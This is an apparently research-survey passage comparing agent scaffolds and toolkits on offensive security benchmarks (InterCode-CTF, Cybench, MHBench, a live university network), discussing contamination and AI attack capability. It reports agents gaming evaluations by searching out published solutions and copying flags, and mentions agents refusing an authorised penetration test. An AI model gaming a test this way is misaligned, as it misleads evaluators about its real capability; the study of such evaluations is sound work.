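On five live contests, EnIGMA led with GPT-4.1 and Gemini and tied with Claude, so the more complicated scaffold was no better when run with the same model. The difference between scaffolds was largest for the highest-scoring model, which is the opposite of what we would see if scaffold gains shrank as models got stronger. However, gaps of three to nine tasks across three models are too little evidence to establish a trend.

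### Memorised answers

Models may also have seen the tasks or their solutions during training, a problem called contamination. Turtayev and colleagues suspected it because their scores were much higher than earlier ones and because an agent based on GPT-3.5-Turbo, when stuck, sometimes produced flags from other tasks. In one case an agent used a website address from a different task, which it had no obvious way of knowing.

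To check, the team asked an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which the team attributed to the tasks being simple. The team concluded that OpenAI's training data probably included part of the benchmark, and that this might explain why GPT models had started out ahead of Gemini.

Contamination can't easily explain the rise from 26 to 81, since GPT-4o had the same training data throughout. But more turns and attempts give a model more chances to recall an answer, and testing whether it can recite flags could miss a model that remembers only the method from a published solution.

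Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, tested newer models by disguising the code in 14 InterCode-CTF tasks and two from Cybench. The disguised programs still worked in the same way, so the original solution method still applied. Nine models, some in more than one reasoning setting, attempted each version in a ReAct loop with a budget of 200,000 tokens:

| Version of the tasks | Solved |
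|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Variables, functions and classes renamed | 97.3% |
| Redundant loops, conditions, functions and comments added together | 64.0% |
| Code run through an obfuscation tool | 28.4% |

The renaming result suggests the models were not relying on familiar names in the code. The obfuscation result is also evidence against simple recall, because a model that had memorised a flag could have submitted it whatever the code looked like. But the changes made the tasks harder as well as less familiar, and 97.9% of failures came from running out of tokens, so the drops don't measure contamination. Honarvar and colleagues also chose tasks models could already solve, and three of the InterCode-CTF tasks required little more than running the supplied program.

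An agent can also look up an answer during the test, which makes any scaffold with search or retrieval hard to assess. When Lee and colleagues added web search to D-CIPHER, its score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, or 62 more solves across 540 combinations of model and task. In the logs they found 71 cases of the agent seeking out existing solutions, and in 63 of them it copied a flag directly, so cheating could account for the entire gain. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) raises the related problem that researchers who train agents on successful runs check the flag but never examine how the agent got it.

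### Retrieval and better tools in CTFAgent

Ji and colleagues ran a cleaner component test on InterCode-CTF. They used GPT-4-Turbo throughout, kept all 100 tasks, and gave CTFAgent one attempt of up to 30 turns at each. CTFAgent adds a retrieval system and environment support to a basic agent. The retrieval system searches nearly 2,000 notes on hacking techniques, which Ji and colleagues extracted from public write-ups of past contests. It searches once when the agent reads a task's code and again when the agent proposes an attack. The environment support consists of a better decompiler, live connections to remote servers, and hints about common mistakes with tools.

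| Agent | InterCode-CTF, of 100 | NYU CTF Bench, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scaffold | 39 | 8 |
| Environment support only | 59 | 13 |
| Retrieval only | 61 | 8 |
| Both | 73 | 18 |

On InterCode-CTF, the gains from the two additions overlap. Environment support added 20 solved tasks on its own but only 12 once the agent had retrieval. Retrieval added 22 on its own and 14 once the agent had the better environment. This is consistent with diminishing returns, although the benchmark's scaffold also differs from CTFAgent in other ways. On the harder NYU tasks, retrieval added nothing until the agent also had the better environment, so the additions seem to have depended on each other. The counts are small, and Ji and colleagues took the baseline of 8 from the benchmark's own paper, which allowed five attempts.

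In Ji and colleagues' tests on InterCode-CTF, the full agent correctly identified the weakness in 82 tasks, compared with 76 without retrieval and 69 without environment support. These counts fit poorly with their conclusion that environment support mainly helps an agent carry out an attack, while retrieval also helps it spot the weakness. A model that can't decompile a program properly, or can't see how a server responds, may not learn enough to recognise the weakness.

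The 14 additional tasks solved with retrieval are the best evidence here that an elaborate component can help an agent that already has decent tools. But the version without retrieval may not have been a strong plain agent. It solved 59 of 100 tasks, while the ten-turn ReAct agent with GPT-4o solved roughly 71 of 85. A different model and possibly more attempts could explain the difference, or the version without retrieval may have lacked simple improvements that would have provided part of the gain from retrieval.

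Retrieving old write-ups also risks giving the agent something close to the answer. A result on newer tasks makes this less worrying. On picoCTF 2024, CTFAgent solved 19 tasks and placed in the top 23.6% of participating teams, while the NYU benchmark's scaffold solved 12 and placed in the top 47.2%. This comparison tests CTFAgent's two additions together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval.

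Ji and colleagues then gave o1-preview the 27 InterCode-CTF tasks that GPT-4-Turbo had not solved, and it solved 11 of them. The total of 84 combines both models' results, since o1-preview never attempted the other 73 tasks. GPT-4-Turbo might also have solved a few more on a second try. Still, the result shows that a retrieval agent could solve more than 73 tasks on this benchmark. The turn budget also still mattered, since 23 of CTFAgent's failures with GPT-4-Turbo ended at the 30-turn limit. More turns would have helped in only some of these cases, because the agent sometimes stopped working on the task and wrote irrelevant remarks, for instance about the importance of CTF contests.

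### Four scaffolds on Cybench

Component tests on one model can't show whether the same scaffold suits another model. In the Cybench paper, Zhang and colleagues compared four scaffolds on both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, counting the best of three attempts at each of 40 tasks. Their standard scaffold, "structured bash", makes the model write a reflection, a plan, a thought and a log of past commands before each action. The "action-only" version drops all four. A third version gives the model a continuous terminal session, or pseudoterminal, so it can keep a program open between commands. A fourth adds web search.

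| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, of 40 | GPT-4o, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured bash | 7 | 7 |
| Action-only | 6 | 5 |
| Pseudoterminal | 8 | 4 |
| Web search | 8 | 6 |

The best scaffold differed by model. Claude did best with the pseudoterminal or web search, and GPT-4o did best with structured bash. When the agents had to answer a series of guiding questions on the way to the flag, Claude again did best with the pseudoterminal, solving 11 tasks, against 7 with structured bash. GPT-4o solved 8 tasks with the pseudoterminal and 9 with structured bash.

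Most of these differences are noise by the coin-toss standard. Two extra attempts raised GPT-4o's structured-bash score from 5 to 7, and switching from structured bash to most of the alternatives lowered its score by the same amount. All four scaffolds also had the same tight limits on turns and memory, so none was a good test of what either model could do on a long task.

The run logs describe one task in which the flag was split into several encoded pieces. With structured bash, GPT-4o decoded one piece, wrote in its reflection that this was only part of the flag, and kept looking. In the action-only version, it submitted an incomplete answer.

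GPT-4o's poor results with the pseudoterminal may also have a mundane cause. Each command had to end with a newline character, the equivalent of pressing Enter. In the logs, GPT-4o often left it out, so the command didn't run. In one attempt, it attributed the failure to the environment and went through eight more rounds of commands before adding the newline, then left it out again. A scaffold that pressed Enter automatically would have fixed this, and the pseudoterminal might then have helped GPT-4o as well.

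## The same model under different scaffolds on new security tasks

The Cybench comparison used models from 2024 and tightly limited scaffolds. Three newer studies each tested one model in scaffolds that separate teams had built. One used unpublished challenges and another used a live computer network, so the models could hardly have memorised the answers. The third reused Cybench with a wider range of scaffolds.

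### Seventeen unpublished challenges

For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran a 24-hour contest with IBM Research on the William & Mary campus in Virginia and gave its 17 new challenges to both human teams and AI agents. Nine challenges were easy, six medium and two hard. Most were slightly harder than those in the university contest that NYU CTF Bench is drawn from.

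The team tested four scaffolds. Claude Code is Anthropic's general coding assistant, which can run any command in a terminal. The NYU agent and the Cybench agent came with the NYU and Cybench benchmarks. The fourth was a proprietary security agent that had finished near the top of an AI-only hacking contest. The team ran each scaffold with three Claude models and allowed up to three attempts per challenge. The spending caps were $3, $5 and $10 for Sonnet 4.5, higher for Opus 4.1 and lower for Haiku 3.5.

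| Solved, of 17 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Scaffold spread in points | 52.9 | 47.1 | 11.8 |
| Scaffold spread in log-odds | 2.42 | 2.37 | 1.23 |

With Sonnet 4.5, for example, the best scaffold's odds were 12:5 and the worst one's were 3:14, so the spread in log-odds is ln(12/5) − ln(3/14) ≈ 2.42. The spread is wider for the two stronger models on both scales. We would expect the opposite if strong models could make up for a poor scaffold. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model determines the maximum performance, since even the best scaffold achieved little with Haiku 3.5.

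Some of this pattern is a floor effect, because Haiku 3.5 never solved more than three challenges and so its spread could not have exceeded 18 points. Chance would also separate the best scaffold from the worst even if all four were equally good, on average by up to about 25 points at Sonnet 4.5's mean score and 18 points at Haiku 3.5's. Haiku's 12-point spread is therefore no evidence that the scaffolds differed, while the spreads for Sonnet and Opus are about twice what chance would produce.

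The log-odds comparison is much less certain. The difference between 2.42 and 1.23 is smaller than its standard error, which is about 1.5 if we treat the scores as independent samples. A constant effect in log-odds is a small change in percentage points when scores are near 0% or 100%. All three models are now old, and we can't tell from 17 challenges where between 0% and 100% a current model would score.

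### What the weaker scaffolds lacked

Tang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to differences in tools. Claude Code and the proprietary agent could install software as needed and type commands directly into a terminal. The two benchmark agents relied on a fixed set of tools or on special functions, such as one for reading files, that may be less familiar to models than ordinary commands.

The clearest case is web hacking. A web challenge often needs a continuing session, in which the agent stays logged in and uses each response to decide what to send next. The NYU agent's network tool did not support such sessions, and an agent whose tool fails this way can use up the rest of its budget trying to repair something outside its control. Neither benchmark agent solved either of the two web challenges with any model. With Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code solved one and the proprietary agent solved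 both. Those two agents solved the same number of challenges in every other category, so their totals differ by one.

But web sessions account for only two of the nine challenges that separate the proprietary agent from the Cybench agent with Sonnet 4.5. Three of the others were in cryptography, which mostly required reading files, writing a script and running it. The NYU agent solved all three with the same model, so a lack of interactive tools can't explain why the Cybench agent solved none of them.

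The Cybench agent didn't run out of budget either. With Sonnet 4.5, it spent less than $3 per challenge on average in every category, although it was allowed $18 across its three attempts. If Tang and colleagues kept the tight limits on turns and memory that Zhang and colleagues originally set for this agent, those limits may have hurt its performance more than any missing tool did, and a tester could change them in minutes.

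The test conditions also differed. The team had to convert the challenges to another format for the Cybench agent, which ran on a Mac. The proprietary agent's developers ran it themselves on a server with 64 processor cores and 756 GB of memory. Claude Code and the NYU agent ran on the same modest virtual machine, so the comparison between them is the cleanest. Claude Code solved four more challenges than the NYU agent with each of the stronger models and the same number with Haiku.

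Even that comparison favours Claude Code, because the team wrote six versions of its prompt and reported the best one. With noisy totals, that choice could easily add a challenge or two to its score. A four-to-nothing split between the scaffolds would still happen by chance one time in eight. The lead appears with both Sonnet and Opus, which strengthens the evidence, but both were tested on the same 17 challenges, so the second result isn't fully independent.

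The general scaffold wasn't better at everything. Claude Code, the NYU agent and the Cybench agent all failed a hard challenge involving the software of an unfamiliar device, but the NYU agent got furthest because it used a decompiler.

The proprietary agent solved 12 challenges with Sonnet 4.5. Its developers then reran the five it had failed, with a person watching who could step in, and solved two more. In one of these, the agent had originally used up its budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine with no display. The person steered it towards reading the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later told it to look more widely. Human judgement is not part of a scaffold, so these two solves don't count towards the ceiling as defined earlier. However, a display and an unblocked download would be part of a scaffold, and the best scaffold in the study had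 neither.

### ARTEMIS on a live network

An elaborate scaffold may help more on a long job than on capture-the-flag challenges, which are short and self-contained. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a large research university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. Ten security professionals, each paid $2,000, searched the network for weaknesses for up to ten hours, and AI agents did the same.

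The team built its own multi-agent scaffold, ARTEMIS, for this kind of work. A supervisor keeps a task list and notes, and assigns jobs to sub-agents with instructions written for each job. Up to eight sub-agents worked at once. A separate module tries to reproduce each reported weakness before submitting it, to filter out duplicates and false alarms. When the supervisor treats the work as finished, ARTEMIS summarises its progress, clears the history and starts a new session.

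There is no flag to find on a real network, so the team scored each valid finding for its difficulty and its importance:

score = *D* + *E* + *W* if the participant exploited the weakness,

score = *D* − 0.2*E* + *W* if the participant only confirmed that it existed.

Here *D* is how hard the weakness was to detect, *E* is how hard it was to exploit, and *W* is a weight for severity: 8 for critical, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. A participant's total is the sum over all valid findings. Three of the scaffolds produced scores with GPT-5 as their only model (CyAgent is another name for the Cybench agent):

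| Scaffold with GPT-5 | Running time | Valid findings | Total score | Professionals outscored, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 16 hours, first 10 counted | 6 | 53.2 | 5 |
| Codex | under 20 minutes | 4 | 38.6 | 2 |
| CyAgent | just under 2 hours | 4 | 19.4 | 0 |

A second version of ARTEMIS scored 95.2 and came second overall, behind one professional. It combined several models, so it doesn't belong in a comparison that holds the model fixed.

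The large score differences rest on very few findings. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 had two critical findings rated 3 for detection and 3 for exploitation, each worth 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points. Its lead over Codex was 14.6 points, so one more finding like these would have brought Codex almost level. Codex and CyAgent had the same number of valid findings, and Codex scored twice as much mainly because its findings were more severe. Each configuration ran only once, on one network. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are too small to test for statistical significance.

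A second difficulty is that Codex ran for less than a thirtieth of ARTEMIS's counted time. ARTEMIS was designed in part to keep a model working for ten hours, so some of the extra time is a real benefit of the scaffold. But a very simple scaffold could also restart Codex each time it stopped and tell it what earlier runs had found. ARTEMIS's sub-agents are modified copies of Codex. Without a test of Codex restarted this way for ten hours, we can't tell how much of the gain came from ARTEMIS's supervisor and how much from the additional work.

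Three other scaffolds found nothing. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and the multi-agent system MAPTA with GPT-5 both refused the task, and Incalmo stalled early because its sequence of steps was too rigid. A score of zero after a refusal doesn't measure how well the model could have done the work. ARTEMIS therefore ranks above "existing scaffolds" partly because some agents refused, and any estimate of the scaffold gain should exclude those refusals.

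The same team also ran ARTEMIS on Cybench. With GPT-5 and one attempt per task, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of tasks and CyAgent solved 45.9%. Those percentages match 18 and 17 tasks out of 37, and Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. On the live network, also with GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and CyAgent scored 19.4. A tester who had only the Cybench result would have concluded that ARTEMIS made no difference to GPT-5's performance. Lin and colleagues argue that ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge and mainly helps a model plan and keep track of a long job, which a single-machine puzzle hardly requires.

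The Cybench scores also give some reason to doubt the lowest row of Tang and colleagues' results. Lin and colleagues list a Cybench score of 55% for CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the combination that solved only 3 of the 17 new challenges. The new challenges may have been harder, and the model may have seen some Cybench solutions in training, but a drop this large could also mean that the second test was set up incorrectly.

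ARTEMIS was well short of a ceiling. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS, which works by typing commands, missed it. Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses that people had found and it had missed, and it found each one with at least one level of hint. GPT-5 could evidently do the work in these cases once it was looking in the right place, so a scaffold that directed its search better, or let it use a browser properly, might have scored higher.

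### Five scaffolds, one mid-range model

*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) compares five scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges to find which is best for security work. All runs used one model, alias2-mini, and the same time limit for each challenge.

| Scaffold with alias2-mini | Origin | Solved, of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | general coding assistant | 15 |
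| Codex | general coding assistant | 15 |
| Mistral Vibe | general coding assistant | 10 |
| GCAI | small security scaffold, tuned automatically on Cybench | 10 |
| CAI | security framework with a restricted set of tools | 7 |

All but one of the paper's authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the model, CAI, GCAI and CSI (a system that runs several scaffolds together). The company therefore has an interest in showing that a combination beats any single scaffold. The finding that two rivals' coding assistants beat the company's own security scaffolds is easier to believe, because it has no obvious reason to want that result.

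The best scaffold solved eight more challenges than the worst, a gap of 24 percentage points (1.13 in log-odds). CAI was at a disadvantage because it also had a limit of $10 and 100 turns per run. The two leading coding assistants, Claude Code and Codex, each solved 15 challenges, 14 of them the same, so the choice between them hardly mattered for this model.

Pooling gave smaller gains than the headline figure of 57.6% suggests. Working separately, Claude Code, Codex, GCAI and CAI solved 17 of the 33 challenges (51.5%) between them, two more than the best one alone. A pooled score should be compared with repeated runs of one scaffold, but each scaffold was run only once on each challenge. In an earlier test by the company, which offers a rough control, alias2-mini solved 16 of the same 33 challenges with up to three attempts at each. The four scaffolds solved one more, which could be due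 to the extra attempt.

The 57.6%, or 19 challenges, came from running the four scaffolds at the same time with a shared file of notes, where each could read the others' findings. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit this sharing, since the same four scaffolds running in parallel without notes had solved 17. However, CAI solved three of the five challenges that the paper names as gained with the notes. CAI never read or wrote to the shared file, so the notes can't have helped it. Luck more likely explains those three, so sharing might explain at most two of the gains.

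The record of these runs is also inconsistent. The paper reports five challenges gained and one lost, which would bring the total to 21, not the reported 19. An appendix lists 19 solves for CAI alone and 29 for the four scaffolds together, while the main results list 7 and 17. The main results come from runs made after the team fixed its measures against cheating, so the appendix's higher numbers may predate the fix. The 57.6% figure is therefore best treated as approximate.

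Going by the challenges the paper names, alias2-mini later solved six of the 16 that it had failed under all four scaffolds. The paper calls those 16 the model's "hard ceiling". The model solved one of the six with Mistral Vibe, one when the four scaffolds ran in parallel, and four when they shared notes. In total, it solved 23 of the 33 challenges at least once, compared with 15 in the best single run.

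Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran all of these tests on a mid-range model, not a frontier one, to avoid saturation on the easier challenges. They accept that stronger models may reduce these differences, but predict that scaffolds will matter more on harder benchmarks. They didn't test either idea.

### General loops and purpose-built wrappers

The results suggest that a scaffold's most important feature is letting a model use ordinary tools freely, and that the amount of machinery around the loop matters less. Claude Code came within one challenge of a specialised proprietary agent, and with alias2-mini it tied with Codex for first place. Researchers had built most of the worst-performing scaffolds for security tasks, around the limits of earlier models. *Cochise* (2026) likewise describes how simpler scaffolds with more capable models gradually replaced complex early ones in research on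 automated penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses).

These results don't fit neatly into the usual contrast between plain and elaborate agents. The Cybench agent did badly, and it is close to a plain agent, with a single loop and no sub-agents or search. Claude Code is a general product with more built in, including a task list and ways to manage a long history. Its success supports using "a loop with good tools" as a baseline, but doesn't show that the barest loop would have done as well.

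A larger study tests that more directly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberPersistBench*, gave agents 203 tasks that involve keeping access to a machine after events such as a restart. Three models ran both in a standard ReAct loop and in a commercial coding assistant, with three attempts per task:

| Model | ReAct loop | Coding assistant | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 64 of 203 (31.5%) | Claude Code: 66 of 203 (32.5%) | 1.0 |
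| GPT-5.6-sol | 86 of 203 (42.4%) | Codex: 81 of 181 (44.8%) | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82 of 203 (40.4%) | Claude Code: 86 of 197 (43.7%) | 3.3 |

The denominators differ because Chen and colleagues left out tasks that a coding assistant's safety policy had blocked on all three attempts. This removed 22 tasks for GPT-5.6-sol, and the model's 2.4-point gain depends on how we treat them. If we count them as failures, Codex falls to 39.9% and does worse than the plain loop. If the plain loop had solved all 22, it would have scored 35.4% on the rest, and Codex would be more than nine points ahead.

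With about 200 tasks, noise could easily explain differences of one to three points, but not a difference of 50. So for these recent models, a plain loop was probably not far behind the commercial assistants. The assistants did help with the early part of the job. Claude Sonnet 5 produced correctly written files on 78.7% of tasks in Claude Code, compared with 62.1% in the plain loop. Most of that advantage disappeared by the end, because the agents still had to get the operating system to accept and run the files. Both kinds of scaffold left more than half the tasks unsolved.

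The choice of general coding agent can still affect scores, however. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 find a flaw in a real program, demonstrate it and then repair it, on 615 tasks with a limit of $10 and 90 minutes each. The model succeeded on 10.6% of tasks (about 65) in Claude Code and 5.4% (about 33) in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The gap is more than three times its standard error. When the model was given the flaw and only had to repair it, it scored 77.4% in Claude Code and 68.9% in OpenHands.

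Shi and colleagues traced the difference to how the two scaffolds read code. OpenHands tended to load whole files into the model's context, while Claude Code searched for the relevant lines. In programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, reading whole files uses up the context window and the budget before the agent has explored very far. How a scaffold reads files is a minor detail compared with planning or teamwork between agents, yet it halved a strong model's score. A tester who ran only OpenHands could not have told from the score that a better way of reading files could double it.

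Purpose-built scaffolds sometimes do about as well as general ones. *CyberGym* (2025), an earlier benchmark of real software flaws, found similar success rates for OpenHands, Codex, EnIGMA and the Cybench agent when all four used GPT-4.1. Together, the four solved 18.4% of tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone, though rerunning a single agent would also have produced some of that gain. GPT-4.1 is weaker than the models in the newer studies, so the similar rates fit the idea that poor scaffolds mainly hold back strong models. But the tasks also differed, and no study has run these four scaffolds on the same tasks with both an old model and a current one.

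The effect of scaffolds is hardest to settle for long tasks across many machines. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) distinguishes failures caused by missing tools from those caused by the task's complexity, which better tools alone don't fix. Its system, PentestGPT v2, adds a tool layer to supply missing tools. To handle complexity, it estimates how hard each line of attack is and uses the estimates to guide a search over alternatives. It compromised four of the five machines in a simulated company network, twice as many as the baseline. Five machines are too few to measure a scaffold gain, as was the one live network used to test ARTEMIS, but both results suggest larger gains on long tasks than those seen on short puzzles.

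## Successive Claude models with and without an attack toolkit

Incalmo, a toolkit from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, raised models' scores on simulated networks by more than any scaffold discussed so far. Anthropic later ran newer Claude models on some of the same networks without it. Together, these results are the closest thing in security to a before-and-after test of whether models stop needing a scaffold as they get stronger.

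### How Incalmo divides the work

In a plain agent, the model writes every command itself. *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks* (Singer, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes Incalmo, a toolkit that has the model choose among five high-level actions instead: scan a network, move to another machine, gain more privileges on a machine, search it for useful information, and copy data out. Incalmo then carries out the action with ordinary code that uses no language model.

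Incalmo also keeps a database of what the attack has found, works out possible routes between machines and maintains connections to the machines it has taken over. The model can query the database and the routes. It decides what to do next and can write short programs that repeat an action across dozens of machines.

The design responds to the ways plain agents failed. ExpertPromptShell, in which the model types its own commands, was the best existing system that Singer and colleagues tested. On two networks, 47% to 90% of its commands were irrelevant to any step the attack needed, depending on the model and network. It also got 6% to 41% of the relevant steps wrong. One such mistake can severely limit the attack, because an agent that fails to enter one machine never finds the machines behind it.

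### Results with the toolkit

Anthropic summarised the first results in June 2025. The researchers tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, including a replica of the network breached at Equifax in 2017. Without Incalmo, no model completed an attack, and the only partial success was Claude Sonnet 3.5 copying one file from one network. With Incalmo, at least one model fully compromised each of five networks, and models partly compromised four others.

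A later version of the paper expanded the benchmark, called MHBench, to 40 networks, 30 of them generated by a program. Singer and colleagues ran Incalmo and ExpertPromptShell on all 40, both with Claude Sonnet 4, in five trials of up to 75 minutes each. A "critical asset" is either a data file to steal or an important machine to take over:

| Result with Sonnet 4 | Incalmo, of 40 networks | ExpertPromptShell, of 40 networks |
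|---|---|---|
| At least one critical asset in at least one trial | 37 | 3 |
| At least one critical asset in every trial | 28 | 0 |
| At least half the critical assets, pooling the trials | 21 | 0 |
| All the critical assets, pooling the trials | 9 | 0 |

The gain in the first row is 85 percentage points, or 5.0 in log-odds. That is about twice the log-odds spread between the best and worst scaffolds on Tang and colleagues' 17 challenges, and far too large to be noise. But success in the first row requires only one stolen file in five attempts. With Incalmo, Sonnet 4 took everything on only nine networks. In some runs it stopped after its first asset, and in many it never queried the toolkit about routes it had yet to try, so even its scores with Incalmo were probably below what it could achieve.

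The baseline also had room for improvement. ExpertPromptShell kept every output in the model's context, including a list of file paths over 30,000 characters long. Shortening long outputs would have been easy and might have helped, but it seems unlikely to have closed a gap of 34 networks.

Small models also did well with Incalmo. Singer and colleagues tested it on the ten original networks with ten models, ranging from GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each model succeeded on six to nine networks. The smaller models together succeeded on nine networks and took every asset on five, while larger models with ExpertPromptShell succeeded on only two and never took every asset.

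With the toolkit, the differences between models nearly disappeared. Sonnet 4 was the strongest model with the plain scaffold, yet the toolkit still raised its score greatly. The gain showed little sign of shrinking up to Sonnet 4, because scores with the plain scaffold had barely risen above zero.

### Sonnet 4.5 on the command line

Anthropic's September 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes tests on nine of the Carnegie Mellon networks, again with five trials. This time Anthropic left Incalmo out because models had improved, and gave the models only a command line on Kali Linux. On four networks, at least one Claude model obtained a critical asset, and Sonnet 4.5 did as well as or better than earlier models on almost every measure. On the other five, no model obtained anything.

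In January 2026, Anthropic published a closer comparison, *AI Models on Realistic Cyber Ranges*, that set Sonnet 4.5 beside Sonnet 3.5 on the Equifax simulation. Adding Singer and colleagues' results for Sonnet 4 gives this picture:

| Model on the Equifax simulation | Command line only | With Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5 | Gave up before finding the targets | Took data from all 48 databases |
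| Sonnet 4 | Took one file | Took data from all 48 databases |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Succeeded in 2 of 5 trials | No published result |

Two successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. It's also unclear how complete the successes were. In *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Sonnet 4.5 can take all of the simulated personal data. But Anthropic's side-by-side comparison of the runs lists "2+" database files for Sonnet 4.5 and 48 for Sonnet 3.5 with the toolkit. Still, the improvement is real, because Sonnet 3.5 on the command line never scanned the right network.

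Sonnet 4.5 recognised a piece of outdated software, remembered a flaw that had been public since 2017 and wrote a working exploit without looking anything up. Sonnet 3.5 had relied on Incalmo's code to do this. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 3.5 could already reason strategically, which became clear once the toolkit handled the details, but lacked the technical knowledge and the ability to recover when its first approach failed.

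Sonnet 4.5 had probably not learned to keep control of many machines the way Incalmo does. In the run Anthropic excerpts, it exploited the original flaw again for each later step instead of setting up a stable connection. Singer and colleagues had seen Sonnet 4 do the same and considered it unreliable, especially as the chain of machines gets longer.

The result also doesn't show that general progress alone replaces a toolkit. Anthropic began emphasising cyber skills in the run-up to Sonnet 4.5's release, so some of the improvement may come from security training. The flaw is also famous and well documented, and a model that can exploit it from memory may do much worse on a network with obscure weaknesses.

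### The gain that remained

We can't calculate Sonnet 4.5's scaffold gain without a run that uses Incalmo. But if the model succeeded on all four of the networks where it made progress, Incalmo could add at most five more, or 56 percentage points. Sonnet 4's gain on the 40 networks was 85 points, so the gain has probably shrunk, although the two sets of networks differ.

The gain from the Incalmo toolkit may still be large for Sonnet 4.5. Older models using it had between them succeeded on nine of the original ten networks. Assuming Anthropic's nine networks were among those ten, the older models had succeeded on at least four of the five where Sonnet 4.5 had no success without it. If Sonnet 4.5 could use the toolkit as well as they did, it would succeed on at least four more networks.

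A model can stop needing a toolkit on some networks long before others, because MHBench attacks range from 5 tasks to 104 and longer attacks have more steps that can fail. If an attack has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and any failure ends the attack, then the chance of completing it is *p*ⁿ. With 20 steps, raising *p* from 90% to 99% lifts that chance from 12% to 82%. With 100 steps, the same improvement lifts it from almost zero to 37%. Real agents can retry failed steps, so this calculation exaggerates the effect.

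### Tests of later models

There appears to be no public comparison of a 2026 model with and without Incalmo. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) list no evaluation on these networks among their cyber tests.

Half of such a comparison exists for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested the model on eight MHBench scenarios, allowing 60 minutes for each. They gave it a command line with standard security tools and used CAI, the Alias Robotics scaffold that came last in the company's own comparison on Cybench. Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags. It captured every flag in the four small and medium scenarios but only 20 of 30 on a larger network called Enterprise A.

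Counting flags makes that last result look better than it was. Opus 4.6 missed ten of the 20 flags, all on the databases, because it never found the way into their part of the network. In Singer and colleagues' version of Enterprise A, the databases hold the only critical assets, so an attack that got no further would count as a failure.

Incalmo with Sonnet 4 had trouble with a similar step. It never succeeded on three of the 40 networks, all of which required a second scan from inside the network, for instance to find a vulnerable server that manages databases. Singer and colleagues think the model did not understand that scans from different places can give different results. If so, the model lacked a planning skill that the toolkit didn't supply and that a newer model may not have fully acquired either. A better scaffold could compensate by prompting the model to scan again after each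 move.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also compared simpler and more elaborate scaffolds on Dante, a commercial practice network with 27 flags. Opus 4.6 captured 14 flags as a single agent and 14 when it could create helpers that worked separately. With helpers that could talk to each other, it captured 19, but only 14 were legitimate because the agent had looked up published solutions. Extra agents therefore made no visible difference to this model, though the evidence is thin because the team reports only the best run for each setup. Unlike Incalmo, the extra agents came with no ready-made hacking skills, so we can infer little about Incalmo from this result.

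Later models can presumably do more of the toolkit's work on their own. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, for example, reports significant improvement on multi-step attack simulations. A new test comparing models with and without a toolkit would therefore need harder networks, so that the toolkit could still make a difference.

All of these networks are also easier than real ones because nobody defends them. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave a defending agent control of every machine on Enterprise A, Opus 4.6 captured no flags. The defender stopped it by making every server unreachable, which few real companies could tolerate.

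### Eliciting a model or adding to it

Taken literally, the definition of the ceiling allows a scaffold that contains a finished attack script. Any model would score 100% with it, but the score would measure the script rather than the model. The simple changes on InterCode-CTF, such as a higher turn limit, are at the other extreme because they contain no hacking knowledge. Incalmo is somewhere in between.

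Much of Incalmo does look like added capability. It has its own library of exploits, which held only five in an early version. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of the tooling with these test scenarios in mind. The success on 37 of 40 networks shows that Incalmo can work on new layouts, but those networks had known kinds of weaknesses, and the same team built both the toolkit and the benchmark.

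Singer and colleagues replaced Incalmo's code for all five actions with agents based on Sonnet 3.5, while keeping the services that record findings and maintain connections. The system then failed on all three networks tested. When they replaced the code for only one action, the system could succeed on all three, depending on the action. The model could evidently perform some of the actions individually but not the whole chain, at least with a limit of ten interactions per action, so for those actions the code added reliability more than knowledge.

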